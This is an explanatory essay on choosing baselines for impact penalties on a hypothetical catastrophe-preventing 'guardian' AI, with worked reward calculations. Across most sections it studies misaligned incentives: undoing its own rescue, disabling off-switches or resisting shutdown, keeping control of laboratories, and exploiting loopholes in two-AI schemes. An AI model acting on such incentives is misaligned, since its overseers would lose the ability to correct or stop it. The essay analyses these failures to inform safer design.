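# What a Catastrophe-Preventing AI's Impact Should Be Measured Against: Choosing the Baseline for an Impact Penalty

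## What an impact penalty measures, and why a protective task is hard for it

An impact penalty is a term that an AI system's designers subtract from its reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. The idea comes from research on side effects, the damage that an AI does while pursuing its goal because its instructions don't penalize that damage. Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI, called an agent, learns to maximize a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for delivering a box across a room gains nothing by avoiding a vase in its way, and one rewarded only for removing a computer virus gains nothing by sparing the user's files.

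Designers can't list everything the agent should leave alone, because the list has no end. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, split the reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. They note that designers get the second part wrong more easily, since it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task. People have already arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so "leave things roughly as they are" is a tolerable substitute for a full list, and an impact penalty expresses that rule in numbers.

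Designers measure an AI's impact as a change from some reference world, called the baseline. For a cleaning robot, the choice of baseline usually makes only a small difference. But an AI whose job is to stop catastrophes must sometimes change a great deal to do it, and the choice of baseline determines whether it may defend forcefully at all and what else it may do once it has started defending.

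### Reward minus penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at every step a total reward of this form:

total reward = r − λ · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world the agent has helped bring about, and s′ is the baseline, the state the designers compare it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty strength λ sets how much each unit of deviation subtracts from the task reward. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for it, but λ is more common.) Designers can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, which helps them diagnose bad behaviour, because a given kind usually comes from one or the other.

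Krakovna and colleagues use two small examples to explain what the formula should achieve. In one, an agent has to get from A to B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. By default, both agents would do something irreversible. A good penalty stops the first agent from breaking the vase, since a detour takes only a little longer, but lets the second break the eggs.

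Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as 5 units of deviation, that the short cut through the vase earns 1 extra point, and that the omelette earns 50. With λ at 1, each penalty is 5 points, so the agent goes around the vase and makes the omelette. With λ at 20, each penalty is 100 points, so the agent doesn't make the omelette. With λ at 0.1, each penalty is half a point, so the agent takes the short cut and breaks the vase. Any λ between 0.2 and 10 gives the behaviour the designer wanted.

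Real designers do not know where those boundaries lie. Lindner and colleagues repeat a warning from Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who proposed an early version of the penalty in 2017, that the range of useful values can be very small and hard to find safely. In practice, people tend to start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. If they lower it in fixed steps, a single step can skip the whole useful range and take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. λ also has to convert units of deviation into units of reward, so it has no natural starting value.

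### A price or a budget

The formula lowers a plan's score according to its impact. The alternative is an impact budget, where the agent picks the highest-scoring plan that stays within a fixed cap on deviation. The two methods are closely related mathematically, but they lead to different plans.

Suppose an agent can choose a modest plan worth 3 points that causes 1 unit of deviation, a bold plan worth 5 points that causes 4 units, or a drastic plan worth 6 points that causes 10 units. If its deviation is capped at 4 units, it chooses the bold plan. It makes the same choice if there is no cap but it loses 0.5 points per unit of deviation, since the modest plan then scores 2.5, the bold plan 3 and the drastic plan 1. Now add an intermediate plan worth 4 points that causes 3 units. The agent chooses this plan under a cap of 3 units, but no penalty rate λ leads it to do so, because the plan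 beats the modest one only if λ is below 0.5 and beats the bold one only if λ is above 1. A designer who wants a middling response may therefore find that no penalty rate produces one.

The other difference, which matters more for what follows, is that a budget forbids deviation beyond a cap but gives the agent no reason to stay below it. An agent allowed 4 units will use all 4 rather than 2 if the extra 2 gain it any reward. A penalty per unit gives the agent a reason to avoid every unit of deviation, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. If the reward for the drastic plan rises from 6 points to 60, the agent chooses that plan even with a penalty of 1 point per unit.

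### Two bad incentives, and two ways of measuring distance

Interference means stopping changes the agent did not cause, in order to keep the world close to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where an agent whose baseline is the starting state moves a dish off the belt, so a hungry customer can't eat it.

Offsetting is undoing the effects of one's own actions to return to the baseline. In one example, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt. The agent lifts it off, collects the reward for doing so, and then puts it back so that it breaks, because the vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent does nothing.

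Krakovna and colleagues trace both incentives to the choice of baseline. Lindner and colleagues add that offsetting can be desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping ought to close it again, before the wind knocks over something inside. The open door is a side effect, whereas the intact vase on the belt was a task effect, a change that was the point of the task, so the agent should not undo it.

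Crude measures of deviation fail quickly. In *Worrying about the Vase*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) considers adding up how far every particle has moved, and objects, among other things, that random events all over the universe would dominate the sum. The two measures that later work relies on are based on the agent's options instead. Relative reachability, proposed by Krakovna and colleagues, takes every state the world could be in and compares how easily the agent could bring it about from the actual world and from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss. Breaking one vase makes the states that contain that vase unreachable, and breaking a hundred rules out many more states, so the penalty is larger. (A simpler test, whether the agent can get back to the baseline at all, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.) Attainable utility, proposed by Turner and his co-workers, uses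 goals instead of states. It takes a collection of goals, which may be quite arbitrary, and compares how well the agent could pursue each one from the actual world and from the baseline. This literature uses the term "Q-value", which the podcast AXRP (2021) explains as how well you can achieve your goal if you take a particular action in a particular state. The penalty is the average change across the goals, and gains count as well as losses.

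A penalty that measures only the size of an agent's changes, and not their harm, can steer the agent badly. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI has an incentive to pick the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is toxic and the waste from another reaction is harmless. No value of λ fixes this. The designers have to specify which changes are worse than others, for instance through the choice of goals in attainable utility, and Lindner and colleagues regard how to do this as an open question.

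### When the wanted result is itself a large change

A guardian AI is an AI that is tasked with preventing catastrophes and may have to act on a large scale to do so. When an agent carries a box, the task effect is tiny and the penalty only has to discourage the agent's other effects, but a guardian's task effect may be the largest change it causes.

Suppose a laboratory holds an engineered pathogen that spreads easily between people. Its containment is failing, and the pathogen will escape within days. A guardian AI notices first. It could warn the laboratory's director, seal the building with the staff inside, quarantine the surrounding city, or close every laboratory in the world that does similar work and keep control of them afterwards. The same result, preventing an epidemic, justifies each of these measures. But they differ enormously in their footprints, meaning the changes they make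 apart from stopping the threat.

That result counts as impact too. If the guardian prevents an epidemic, the world differs from one in which it did nothing, both in who is alive and in what millions of people do next year. If the designers subtract a penalty scaled by λ, they must either lower λ until the reward for the rescue outweighs its penalty, which also weakens the penalty on the footprint, or raise the reward, in which case a slightly better chance of success can outweigh the penalty for a much larger footprint. If they cap total impact instead, the cap has to be at least as large as the impact of averting an epidemic, and a cap that size also permits other changes just as large. Starting with a strict penalty or cap and loosening it slowly works less well too, because it depends on a wide gap between acceptable plans, which should be close to the baseline, and disastrous ones, which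 should be far from it, and here the acceptable plan is already far from it.

A better deviation measure helps only in part. Relative reachability penalizes only the loss of options, so it might penalize the guardian rather little for averting an epidemic, which mostly keeps options open. But it considers only options the agent itself could bring about, and an AI that takes over the world's laboratories gains such options, which this measure would not penalize. Attainable utility would penalize that gain, but it would also penalize much of the rescue.

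Offsetting also gets worse as the stakes rise. TurnTrout's list of faults in earlier impact measures includes an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved, to keep its overall impact low.

Under the same post, a commenter asked whether avoiding side effects would matter in the long run, since users will give an advanced AI tasks that can't be done without large side effects, such as "make money" or "win this war". To win a war acceptably, the AI would have to spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely, yet not value civilian lives so highly that human shields become an unbeatable tactic. The commenter argued that an AI that understood its users this well would need no separate penalty. TurnTrout replied that this assumes the AI's values are already right. People may not know whether those values are right, and an impact measure, like an off switch, is extra protection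 in case they are wrong.

The commenter then asked Turner whether low impact could work for a task like "win this war". As a partial answer, one reply in the thread suggested giving the AI one variable in the world to change, accepting the consequences of that change, and keeping all other effects few. This is hard to do for a war because so much of what counts as winning is psychological or social. A single military objective is easier to specify, and so is "this pathogen stays in this building". Even in the laboratory case, though, it is still unclear which effects follow from the rescue and which the guardian added.

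Much of the answer depends on the world with which the designers compare the guardian's conduct. There are four candidates:

- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the AI never acted, or had nobody ever switched it on.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the AI done nothing in place of its latest action only.
- The minimal-response baseline is the world after the least impactful response that would still stop the leak with a stated probability.
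- The institutional baseline is the world after the response that a competent human institution would have made to the same leak.

### What happens by default, and what should happen

In work on side effects, a baseline describes what happens by default, so that the penalty leaves out changes the agent did not cause. It does not describe how things ought to go. Krakovna and colleagues defend the inaction baseline on the ground that whatever happens without the agent also happens in the comparison world, so the agent is not penalized for it. If a person dies while an AI is switched off, the death is not part of the AI's impact, but accepting this does not mean approving of the death.

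The penalty could be smaller for departures from a bad default, but then someone would have to tell the agent what should happen in each environment. Designers turned to impact penalties largely to avoid that work. The literature does sometimes make such judgments, though. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy, and they note that for an AI controlling a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

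The two inaction baselines for a guardian describe defaults, while the minimal-response and institutional baselines describe what someone ought to do about the leak. That second pair requires human judgement about what probability of success is enough or which institution is competent. Whether this is a defect or the reason to choose them depends on how bad the default is.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the default world in another way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* draws the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at how good the world would be, by human preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this line but is hardly catastrophic, so they judge how bad an outcome is by how far it has fallen towards a second reference value, that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Here the baseline does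 carry a value, and in the laboratory example, where an epidemic is on its way, that value is very low. An AI that stopped the leak by ruinous means could still finish above it.

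## The world without the AI as baseline

The simplest reference world is the world as it is when the designers switch the AI on. Researchers call this the starting-state baseline, and it takes no computation because the designers only have to record one state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a paper on test environments that keep changing by themselves, points out that this baseline counts everything that would have happened anyway as a side effect.

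In the laboratory example, this baseline gives the guardian a reason to stop the pathogen, since an epidemic would take the world far from the recorded state. But it gives the guardian the same reason to stop an election, a new railway or a generation of children. A cleaning robot with this fault can do little worse than take a dish off a sushi belt. A system strong enough to stop an epidemic can stop many other things, and its reason to do so keeps growing as the world moves further from the record. It would end up ruling, by deciding which changes go ahead, although nobody gave it that job. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, drop this baseline early on because so much stagnation seems undesirable.

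Taking a new record every day would let slow changes happen without penalty, but it could give the AI a strong reason to stop its operators from switching it off. If the deviation measure is based on what the AI can achieve, a world in which it has just been switched off is very different from the previous day's world.

### Comparing "on" with "off"

The inaction baseline measures impact against a forecast of how the world would be if the AI had never acted, instead of a record of how it was. The forecast includes elections and births, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to prevent them, and nobody has to specify which changes are good. The forecast also starts from the day of deployment, so small changes add up, and the AI can't avoid the penalty for a drastic result by reaching it through steps that each look harmless.

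Another advantage of the inaction baseline is that it gives a guardian a reason to give up emergency powers. People who grant such powers usually worry that the holder will keep them. Suppose the guardian takes control of the door locks in every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. In the world without the AI, the laboratories control their own doors, so the guardian can lower its penalty by handing the locks back once the danger has passed.

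All this needs a precise meaning for "the world without the AI", which Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) supplied in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They consider an AI so capable that harmless instructions become dangerous. If asked to filter spam, it might shut down the internet. Their remedy is also to subtract a penalty from the task score. They cap that score and choose a task on which the AI can get close to the cap fairly easily, so that it can't score enough to outweigh an enormous impact.

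Next, the designers send the start signal down a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI switches on only if the signal gets through. "Off" is now an ordinary physical event, so the AI can predict what would follow from it, as it can for any unlikely event. The designers don't have to make "off" likely. The probability of rain given a north wind doesn't depend on how often the wind blows from the north, and in the same way the forecast given "off" is well defined even if the signal gets through almost every time. Armstrong used a similar device in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where a master AI writes the program for a second AI and a random event occasionally erases the program on its way out.

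The AI then compares the two forecasts. It can't compare them atom by atom, because the worlds would differ in every detail simply because the signal got through in one of them. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by the values of a very large number of unrelated variables, perhaps billions. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same values belong to the same cell, and one version of the penalty is the largest gap between the two forecasts for any cell:

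R = max over cells |P(cell | on) − P(cell | off)|

The AI only estimates the variables, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The designers must leave out any variable tied directly to the signal, such as the AI's own electricity use.

Since R compares probabilities, it counts only effects the AI can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. Because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for the other candidate, who wins. The breakfast had a huge effect, but nobody could have predicted which way it would go, so the probabilities don't change and the AI gets no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest putting the AI in a sealed box to keep people from noticing whether it is on, so that the two worlds differ only through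 what the AI decides to do.

### What "off" would really look like

Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably just try to switch the AI on again. They think designers could adapt other methods to keep the AI from taking this into account. The problem matters a good deal for a guardian. If the laboratory's containment is failing and the signal doesn't get through, the operators will retry within minutes, so the "off" world will contain the same rescue a few minutes late. The rescue would then incur almost no penalty, but the same would be true of everything else the guardian does, because the designers would be measuring it against itself. A similar fault arises when two AIs each count the other as backup.

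Lindner and colleagues also distinguish between an AI that nobody deployed and one that is present but does nothing, because an idle AI can change how people behave. They give the example of an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI does nothing from the start, nobody is steering, whereas if nobody had deployed it, the human would still be driving. Similarly, if a guardian AI has taken over from human inspectors, a forecast in which it sits idle includes no inspectors, while a forecast in which nobody deployed it includes all of them. The second forecast is the fairer comparison, and Armstrong and Levinstein's signal is meant to produce it. Producing it gets harder each year as the inspectors retire and people forget how the work was done.

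Marklund and colleagues include the world without the AI in their model. The usual model of an AI's surroundings, a Markov decision process, has a table for each action the AI can take, giving the probability of moving from any state of the world to any other. They add one more table, the no-agent transition matrix, for what happens when nobody deploys the AI, including whatever people would go on to do. In their worked example, people gradually move the world towards a state they want. Without the AI, the course of events is worth about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the good position people have already reached and 3.7 from improvements still to come. A course of events unrelated to human wishes is worth 0. An outcome is catastrophic to degree one half if it is worth no more than 3.9, halfway between 0 and 7.8.

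They warn that the definition is meaningful only if the undeployed world is worth more than the unrelated one, and say that the opposite happens only in contrived cases, such as one where people start in a bad position and tend to make it worse. But it can also happen in a realistic case, when a catastrophe is approaching. Suppose the undeployed world is worth −4 because an epidemic is on its way. The midpoint between the two worlds is then −2, and an AI that raised the value to −3 would count as catastrophic even though it did better than no AI. This mainly affects a guardian deployed during an emergency. If people deploy it in quiet times, when the chance of such an epidemic is 1%, the expected value of the undeployed world falls only from 7.8 to about 7.7, and the definition still works.

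### Why the guardian would undo its own rescue

Unlike Marklund and colleagues' definition, an impact penalty can apply to improvements as well as harm. The epidemic happens in the inaction baseline, so preventing it may be the largest deviation the guardian can cause. Once the guardian has collected its reward, the easiest way to reduce that deviation is to let the epidemic happen after all.

Suppose the guardian gets 10 points for stopping the leak, and the designers measure its deviation from the baseline once, at the end of the year. A world without the epidemic is 100 units from the baseline, and sealing the building adds 2 more. With λ at 1, doing nothing scores 0 and a lasting rescue scores −92. But the guardian can seal the building, collect the reward, and unlock the doors a week later. The epidemic then starts a little late, the deviation is perhaps 3 units, and the plan scores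 7. If the designers lower λ to 0.05, the lasting rescue scores 4.9, which is better than doing nothing, but the temporary one scores 9.85. At every λ above zero, the guardian scores higher by undoing the rescue.

The AI could undo its rescue without violence, just by no longer holding a door shut. The longer it waits, the more harm this does. Naiff and Goel point out that other people may have made decisions that rely on a change, so reversing it long afterwards can do severe damage. For example, a city that believes the danger is over will have sent its emergency staff home. If the designers penalize deviation from the baseline at every step, a single action keeps adding to the penalty, so the AI always has a reason to undo the rescue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) gives this accumulation as a reason to reject the inaction baseline.

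A commenter under *The mathematics of reduced impact* imagined an accidental version. Someone asks an Oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whether a certain computer program ever stops. The answer "yes" makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the Oracle realizes this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Another participant had already answered a similar worry by noting that the AI can always do nothing. If its task score lies between 0 and 1, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1, so designers need only make sure that drastic plans have penalties above that. This prevents many drastic plans, but it has the wrong effect on the guardian, because the lasting rescue gets a high penalty and the plan that ends in an epidemic gets a low one.

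Designers could reduce the problem by scoring the guardian's whole policy in advance. If the yearly chance of a leak is 1%, then on the day of deployment the "on" and "off" worlds differ by at most one percentage point in the probability of an epidemic, so a policy of stopping leaks receives a very small penalty. The difference becomes large only after the guardian sees containment failing. But the same reduction applies to everything else the guardian plans to do in a leak. A policy of taking permanent control of the world's laboratories whenever one of them leaks also raises the probability of a takeover by only one percentage point, so it receives nearly the same small penalty.

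### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the problem on the largest scale by considering a pivotal act, a decisive step that people take with a powerful AI to reduce the risk that some other AI destroys the world. If the act works, its consequences reach many galaxies that a hostile AI would otherwise have consumed. He suggests that an impact penalty might then lead the AI to carry out the act in whatever way is least likely to work, or to bring the risk back to its previous level afterwards. The intended consequence might also be so large that the impact measure no longer registers anything else.

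To see how this last failure happens, suppose the measure is the largest gap in probability across separate yes-or-no variables, a simpler version of Armstrong and Levinstein's. The probability of an epidemic is 0.90 with the guardian off and 0.05 with it on, a gap of 0.85. If the guardian also closed every similar laboratory in the world, the probability of a general closure would rise from 0.01 to 0.80, a gap of 0.79. The largest gap would still be 0.85, so the closure would add nothing to the penalty. Summing the gaps would penalize the closure, but it would also penalize every good consequence of the rescue.

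Exempting every consequence of success from the penalty would allow too much. If the task is to paint all cars pink, the penalty should exempt people noticing the colour but not paint made of self-copying machines, though both follow from the painting. Separating the two by asking which one people would mind brings back the human judgement that impact penalties were supposed to avoid. One could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Most ways of painting a car let people see the colour, and few release self-copying machines. In the laboratory example, this rule would exempt the survival of millions of people, since any way of stopping the leak has that result, but it would count a permanent takeover. However, if most ways of stopping such a leak involved a city-wide quarantine, the rule would exempt the quarantine too, and the penalty would give the guardian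 no reason to avoid one even if it could. Designers who know the threat in advance may do better to write a short list of permitted consequences and have the guardian refer any other large effect to its operators.

### Paying for the rescue to last

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and four co-authors reply that the reward should deal with the offsetting. They accept that the inaction baseline lets an agent undo its own actions, and they consider this an advantage when the action is a side effect, such as leaving a door open. To keep the agent from undoing the task itself, they propose rewarding every state in which the task remains done. In the vase example, the agent would get 1 for each state with an intact vase and 0 otherwise, instead of a single reward for taking the vase off the belt. If it put the vase back and the vase broke, it would lose the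 later rewards. They think it reasonable to expect designers to write such a reward, because keeping the vase intact is part of the task.

The designers would reward the guardian for each year without an epidemic, and the reward would have to exceed the penalty for the epidemic's absence. This removes the incentive to unlock the doors a week later. It is probably the best proposed fix for the inaction baseline, but Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to it, all of which are stronger for a guardian than for an agent that looks after a vase.

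They object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded state. Suppose λ is 1 and the averted epidemic again counts as 100 units. Sealing the building works 90% of the time and has a footprint of 2 units. Closing every similar laboratory worldwide works 98% of the time and has a footprint of 10. The yearly reward has to be a little over 100, or the guardian won't attempt the rescue. Once it is over 200, the extra 8 percentage points outweigh the extra footprint, and the guardian closes the laboratories. So the designers have to set the reward between roughly 100 and 200, or between roughly 1,000 and 1,100 if the threat is ten times as large and the two plans are unchanged. The worse the catastrophe, the more precisely they must predict how much deviation its absence will cause, and hardly anyone could predict that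 to within 10%.

Lindner and colleagues also note that many tasks have no finished state because the agent receives its reward gradually. Guarding against catastrophes is one such task. A possible solution is to reward the AI for every year without an epidemic, but its reward then depends on what everyone does, including laboratories with no connection to the original leak. This gives the AI a reason to control anything that might start an epidemic. Wherever the reward applies, the inaction baseline therefore loses its main advantage, which is that the AI leaves other people's changes alone.

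The remaining objection is that an agent rewarded for as long as the task stays done has a reason to prevent its operators from shutting it down. The designers could promise to also reward the agent for good years after a shutdown. That might be enough for the agent with the vase, because the vase is safe once it is off the belt. But a guardian will usually expect, often correctly, that catastrophes will become more likely without it, so it would still have a reason to resist shutdown.

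If designers can't write a reward of this kind, they can restart the baseline whenever the agent earns its reward. After the leak is stopped, the guardian would compare the actual world with a forecast that begins at that moment and contains no epidemic, so it would have no reason to bring one back. But the new baseline also includes everything the guardian did to stop the leak. If it still controls the laboratories' locks when the baseline restarts, the penalty gives it no reason to hand them back, so restarting loses the advantage with emergency powers.

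### Getting a large effect out of low-impact AIs

Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that their penalty might block the results people want. Tuning λ is difficult, and they worry that no setting may work. News that an AI had acted might itself affect economic policy or the later development of AI, leaving the AI with no useful low-impact action. People usually know which benefits they want from an AI better than they know which harms to fear, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting specific wanted effects from the penalty.

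One way to loosen the penalty is to exempt the AI's message from it. The designers compare the "on" and "off" worlds on the assumption that the same message went out in both. To make this possible, a second system sends random messages when the AI is off, so that every message has some chance of appearing without the AI. If the guardian advises the director to seal the east wing, the penalty does not count the consequences of that advice, including the epidemic that never happens, so the guardian has no reason to reverse them. The penalty still applies to anything the guardian does by other routes. But it no longer restrains the message, which Armstrong and Levinstein say could be very dangerous. Even if the message persuaded a government to close every laboratory, the penalty would not count the effects.

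Another way to let the AI have a useful effect is to assume a result in the baseline instead of a message. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, the AI gives stock market advice, and a year later its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The AI must then keep the world close to one in which it was off, some random advice arrived, and the owners got rich anyway. It makes the lucky outcome more likely without making the rest of the world any stranger than luck would have. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a probability pump, and they want the lucky outcome to have a fair chance of happening without the AI.

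In the laboratory example, the baseline is the world where the AI was off and no epidemic followed. This removes the guardian's reason to bring the epidemic back, and it also sets a standard for its methods. Suppose that one leak in ten causes no epidemic without the AI, mostly because a night inspector notices the fault. The guardian then has to leave the world much as it would be if an inspector had noticed the leak. The standard fails for the threats that most need a guardian. Suppose instead that only one leak in a million caused no epidemic, nearly always because a fire had destroyed the laboratory and everyone in it. The guardian could then burn the laboratory down and stay close to its baseline.

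One design splits the defence between two AIs. Suppose people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim it, because saving the Earth is a large effect. The designers instead build two AIs, Alice and Bob, each with its own start signal that may fail. Alice's objective counts only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss whatever she does, so she can give the correct x-coordinate without having a large impact, and her task score rewards her for giving it. Bob's objective works the same way for the y-coordinate. Both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid. Each AI would still be penalised for hiding something dangerous in its coordinate or escaping from its box, because those acts would have effects even if the other AI were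 off.

Designers can also split some other problems between two AIs, such as a yes-or-no question. One AI answers an unrelated yes-or-no question that is too hard for people, and the other says whether the real question has the same answer. People can work out the real answer only by combining the two replies. Most problems are harder to split.

The device also has a loophole. Armstrong described it in *high impact from low impact* and called it a critical flaw in *high impact from low impact continued*. Instead of giving the coordinate herself, Alice could build a robot that gives it if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Her low-impact rule covers only the worlds where Bob is off, and the robot behaves perfectly in those, so her programming doesn't penalize building it. But Bob is actually on, so the robot would do something else.

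Vanessa Kosoy, an AI-safety researcher, raised a different doubt in a comment under Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a complete mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to an AI that only does mathematics. But if they want the AI to work out the physics itself, even a "correct" x-coordinate can be dangerous, because it might affect the world through a mechanism nobody intended.

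Even without these flaws, the device fits a standing guardian badly, because a guardian has to watch the world. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their scheme fails if the two AIs can move around and observe each other. Each must then act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on, and its behaviour is likely to become undefined. They considered having each AI learn a general idea of low impact from the worlds where the other is off, then apply it when both are on. But the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts" also describes low impact in the worlds where the other AI is off, and they know of no easy way to tell such artificial rules from natural ones. In *presidents asteroids natural categories and reduced impact*, Armstrong also finds that the two halves of the instruction conflict, since giving the correct coordinate is no longer low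 impact when both AIs are on.

The scheme could therefore suit a pair of sealed AI advisers that people consult once, about a threat whose solution can be split into two numbers. It may not suit an AI that keeps permanent watch, because that AI would see an asteroid change course and know from then on that its partner was running.

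## Doing nothing at each step as baseline

The inaction baseline gives the guardian a reason to undo its rescue because the comparison world is one where the AI has done nothing since deployment. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this with a stepwise inaction baseline. It replaces only the AI's latest action with doing nothing, so everything the AI did earlier is part of the comparison world too.

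Doing nothing counts here as an action, the no-op, which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that moment. Turner and colleagues combined the new baseline with attainable utility. If the agent takes action a in state s, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue goal i after that action. The designers divide the sum by what the agent could achieve across all the goals after a no-op, so that the result doesn't depend on the units in which they wrote the goals.

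### Paying for each action once

Suppose again that the guardian gets 10 points for stopping the leak, that λ is 1, and that sealing the building has a footprint of 2 units. The pathogen won't escape for days, so a guardian that did nothing for an hour could still seal the building afterwards. Sealing it now differs from doing nothing only in the locked doors, so the penalty is 2 points and the rescue scores 8. If the guardian unlocks the doors a week later, the designers compare the unlocked building with the one it would otherwise have left sealed, and subtract another 2 points. The temporary rescue then scores 6, so the guardian gains nothing by unlocking the doors.

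The stepwise baseline also depends only on the state just before the latest action. If a guardian has operated for ten years, designers using the stepwise baseline only have to forecast what happens if it pauses now, while those using the inaction baseline have to forecast ten years of a world without it. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that a reward depends on the present state and not on how that state was reached. The stepwise baseline fits that assumption, but the inaction baseline doesn't, because the inaction baseline depends on how much time has passed.

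Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things well when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at that time would arrange them well, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. The stepwise baseline therefore suits a guardian whose rescues other people build on. When the city sends its emergency staff home because the danger is over, that decision becomes part of the comparison world, and the guardian has no reason to act as if it had never happened.

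An agent measured against doing nothing from the present onward also has less reason to resist shutdown. Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, described such a case in 2018. An agent thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that its operator will switch it off, then sees the operator getting the off-switch ready. From then on, the baseline is a world in which the operator shuts it down. Disabling the switch would bring a penalty of 1.9, while the most reward it can get from its task is 1, so it does nothing and the operator switches it off. By contrast, a guardian whose designers reward it for every year without an epidemic has an incentive to resist shutdown.

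Researchers still use the idea. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses the stepwise baseline for an agent meant to help others. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a fixed baseline action but adjusts λ while the system runs, to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

### Forecasting what follows

In this simple form, the penalty misses any delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al.) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is still intact, so the world has hardly changed. By the time the vase hits the ground, doing nothing a moment earlier would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

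Designers can catch such harm with an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. In one forecast, the agent lets go of the vase and then does nothing. In another, it does nothing at all and so keeps hold. The vase breaks only in the first, and the designers penalize the agent for the difference as soon as it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at a single later moment, which misses any harm that appears after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment and give the nearer ones more weight.

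Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show how much the forecasts, or rollouts, can change the penalty. An operator will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. The only other goal in the agent's collection is to stay on, worth 1 point per step. In their experiments each step counts for 0.4% less than the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250 points. An agent that disables the switch at once can collect all 250, while one that does nothing for a step can still disable it on the next and collect 249. Without rollouts, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1 point. With rollouts, the designers compare staying on with an actual shutdown, and the penalty is about 250.

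The same calculation penalizes the guardian for preventing the epidemic. In the off-switch example, a shutdown is coming by default, the agent can prevent it, and the designers want a large penalty for doing so. Like the shutdown, the epidemic is coming by default, and the guardian can prevent it by sealing the building. The epidemic occurs in the forecast where the guardian stays idle but not in the one that starts from a sealed building. Sealing the building therefore counts as 102 units of deviation instead of 2, and with λ at 1 the rescue scores −92, the same as a lasting rescue under the inaction baseline. If the designers add forecasts to penalize the guardian for delayed harm, they also penalize it for averting a delayed disaster.

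This baseline still has the advantage of penalizing the guardian if it undoes the rescue. Unlocking the doors a week later would bring the epidemic back, which adds another 102 units of impact compared with leaving them sealed. If the designers lower λ to 0.05, the lasting rescue scores 4.9 and the temporary one −0.2. The guardian will carry out the rescue and leave it in place as long as λ is below about 0.098. But if it can also close every similar laboratory in the world, with the same odds and footprints as before, it will do so at any λ below 0.05. The designers therefore have to set λ between 0.05 and about 0.098, a range whose top is only about twice its bottom. They faced the same difficulty when they rewarded the guardian for every year without an epidemic.

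A shorter forecast would lower the penalty for the rescue. If the designers look only three days ahead and the epidemic would take two weeks to become visible, sealing the building goes back to counting as about 2 units. But then the guardian would also not be penalized for any harm it causes that takes longer than three days to appear. Naiff and Goel list the choice of a long enough window among the unsolved problems of this baseline, and for a guardian, a longer window can also raise the penalty for rescues.

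Another approach is to penalize only losses, as relative reachability does, so that the rescue incurs little penalty. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains as well because of shutdown. If only losses count, an agent that expects its operators to shut it down can hide in the factory without penalty, since hiding gains it options. To keep options open, the guardian would both stop a pathogen from escaping and stop its operators from switching it off, and a measure that counts only losses penalizes neither.

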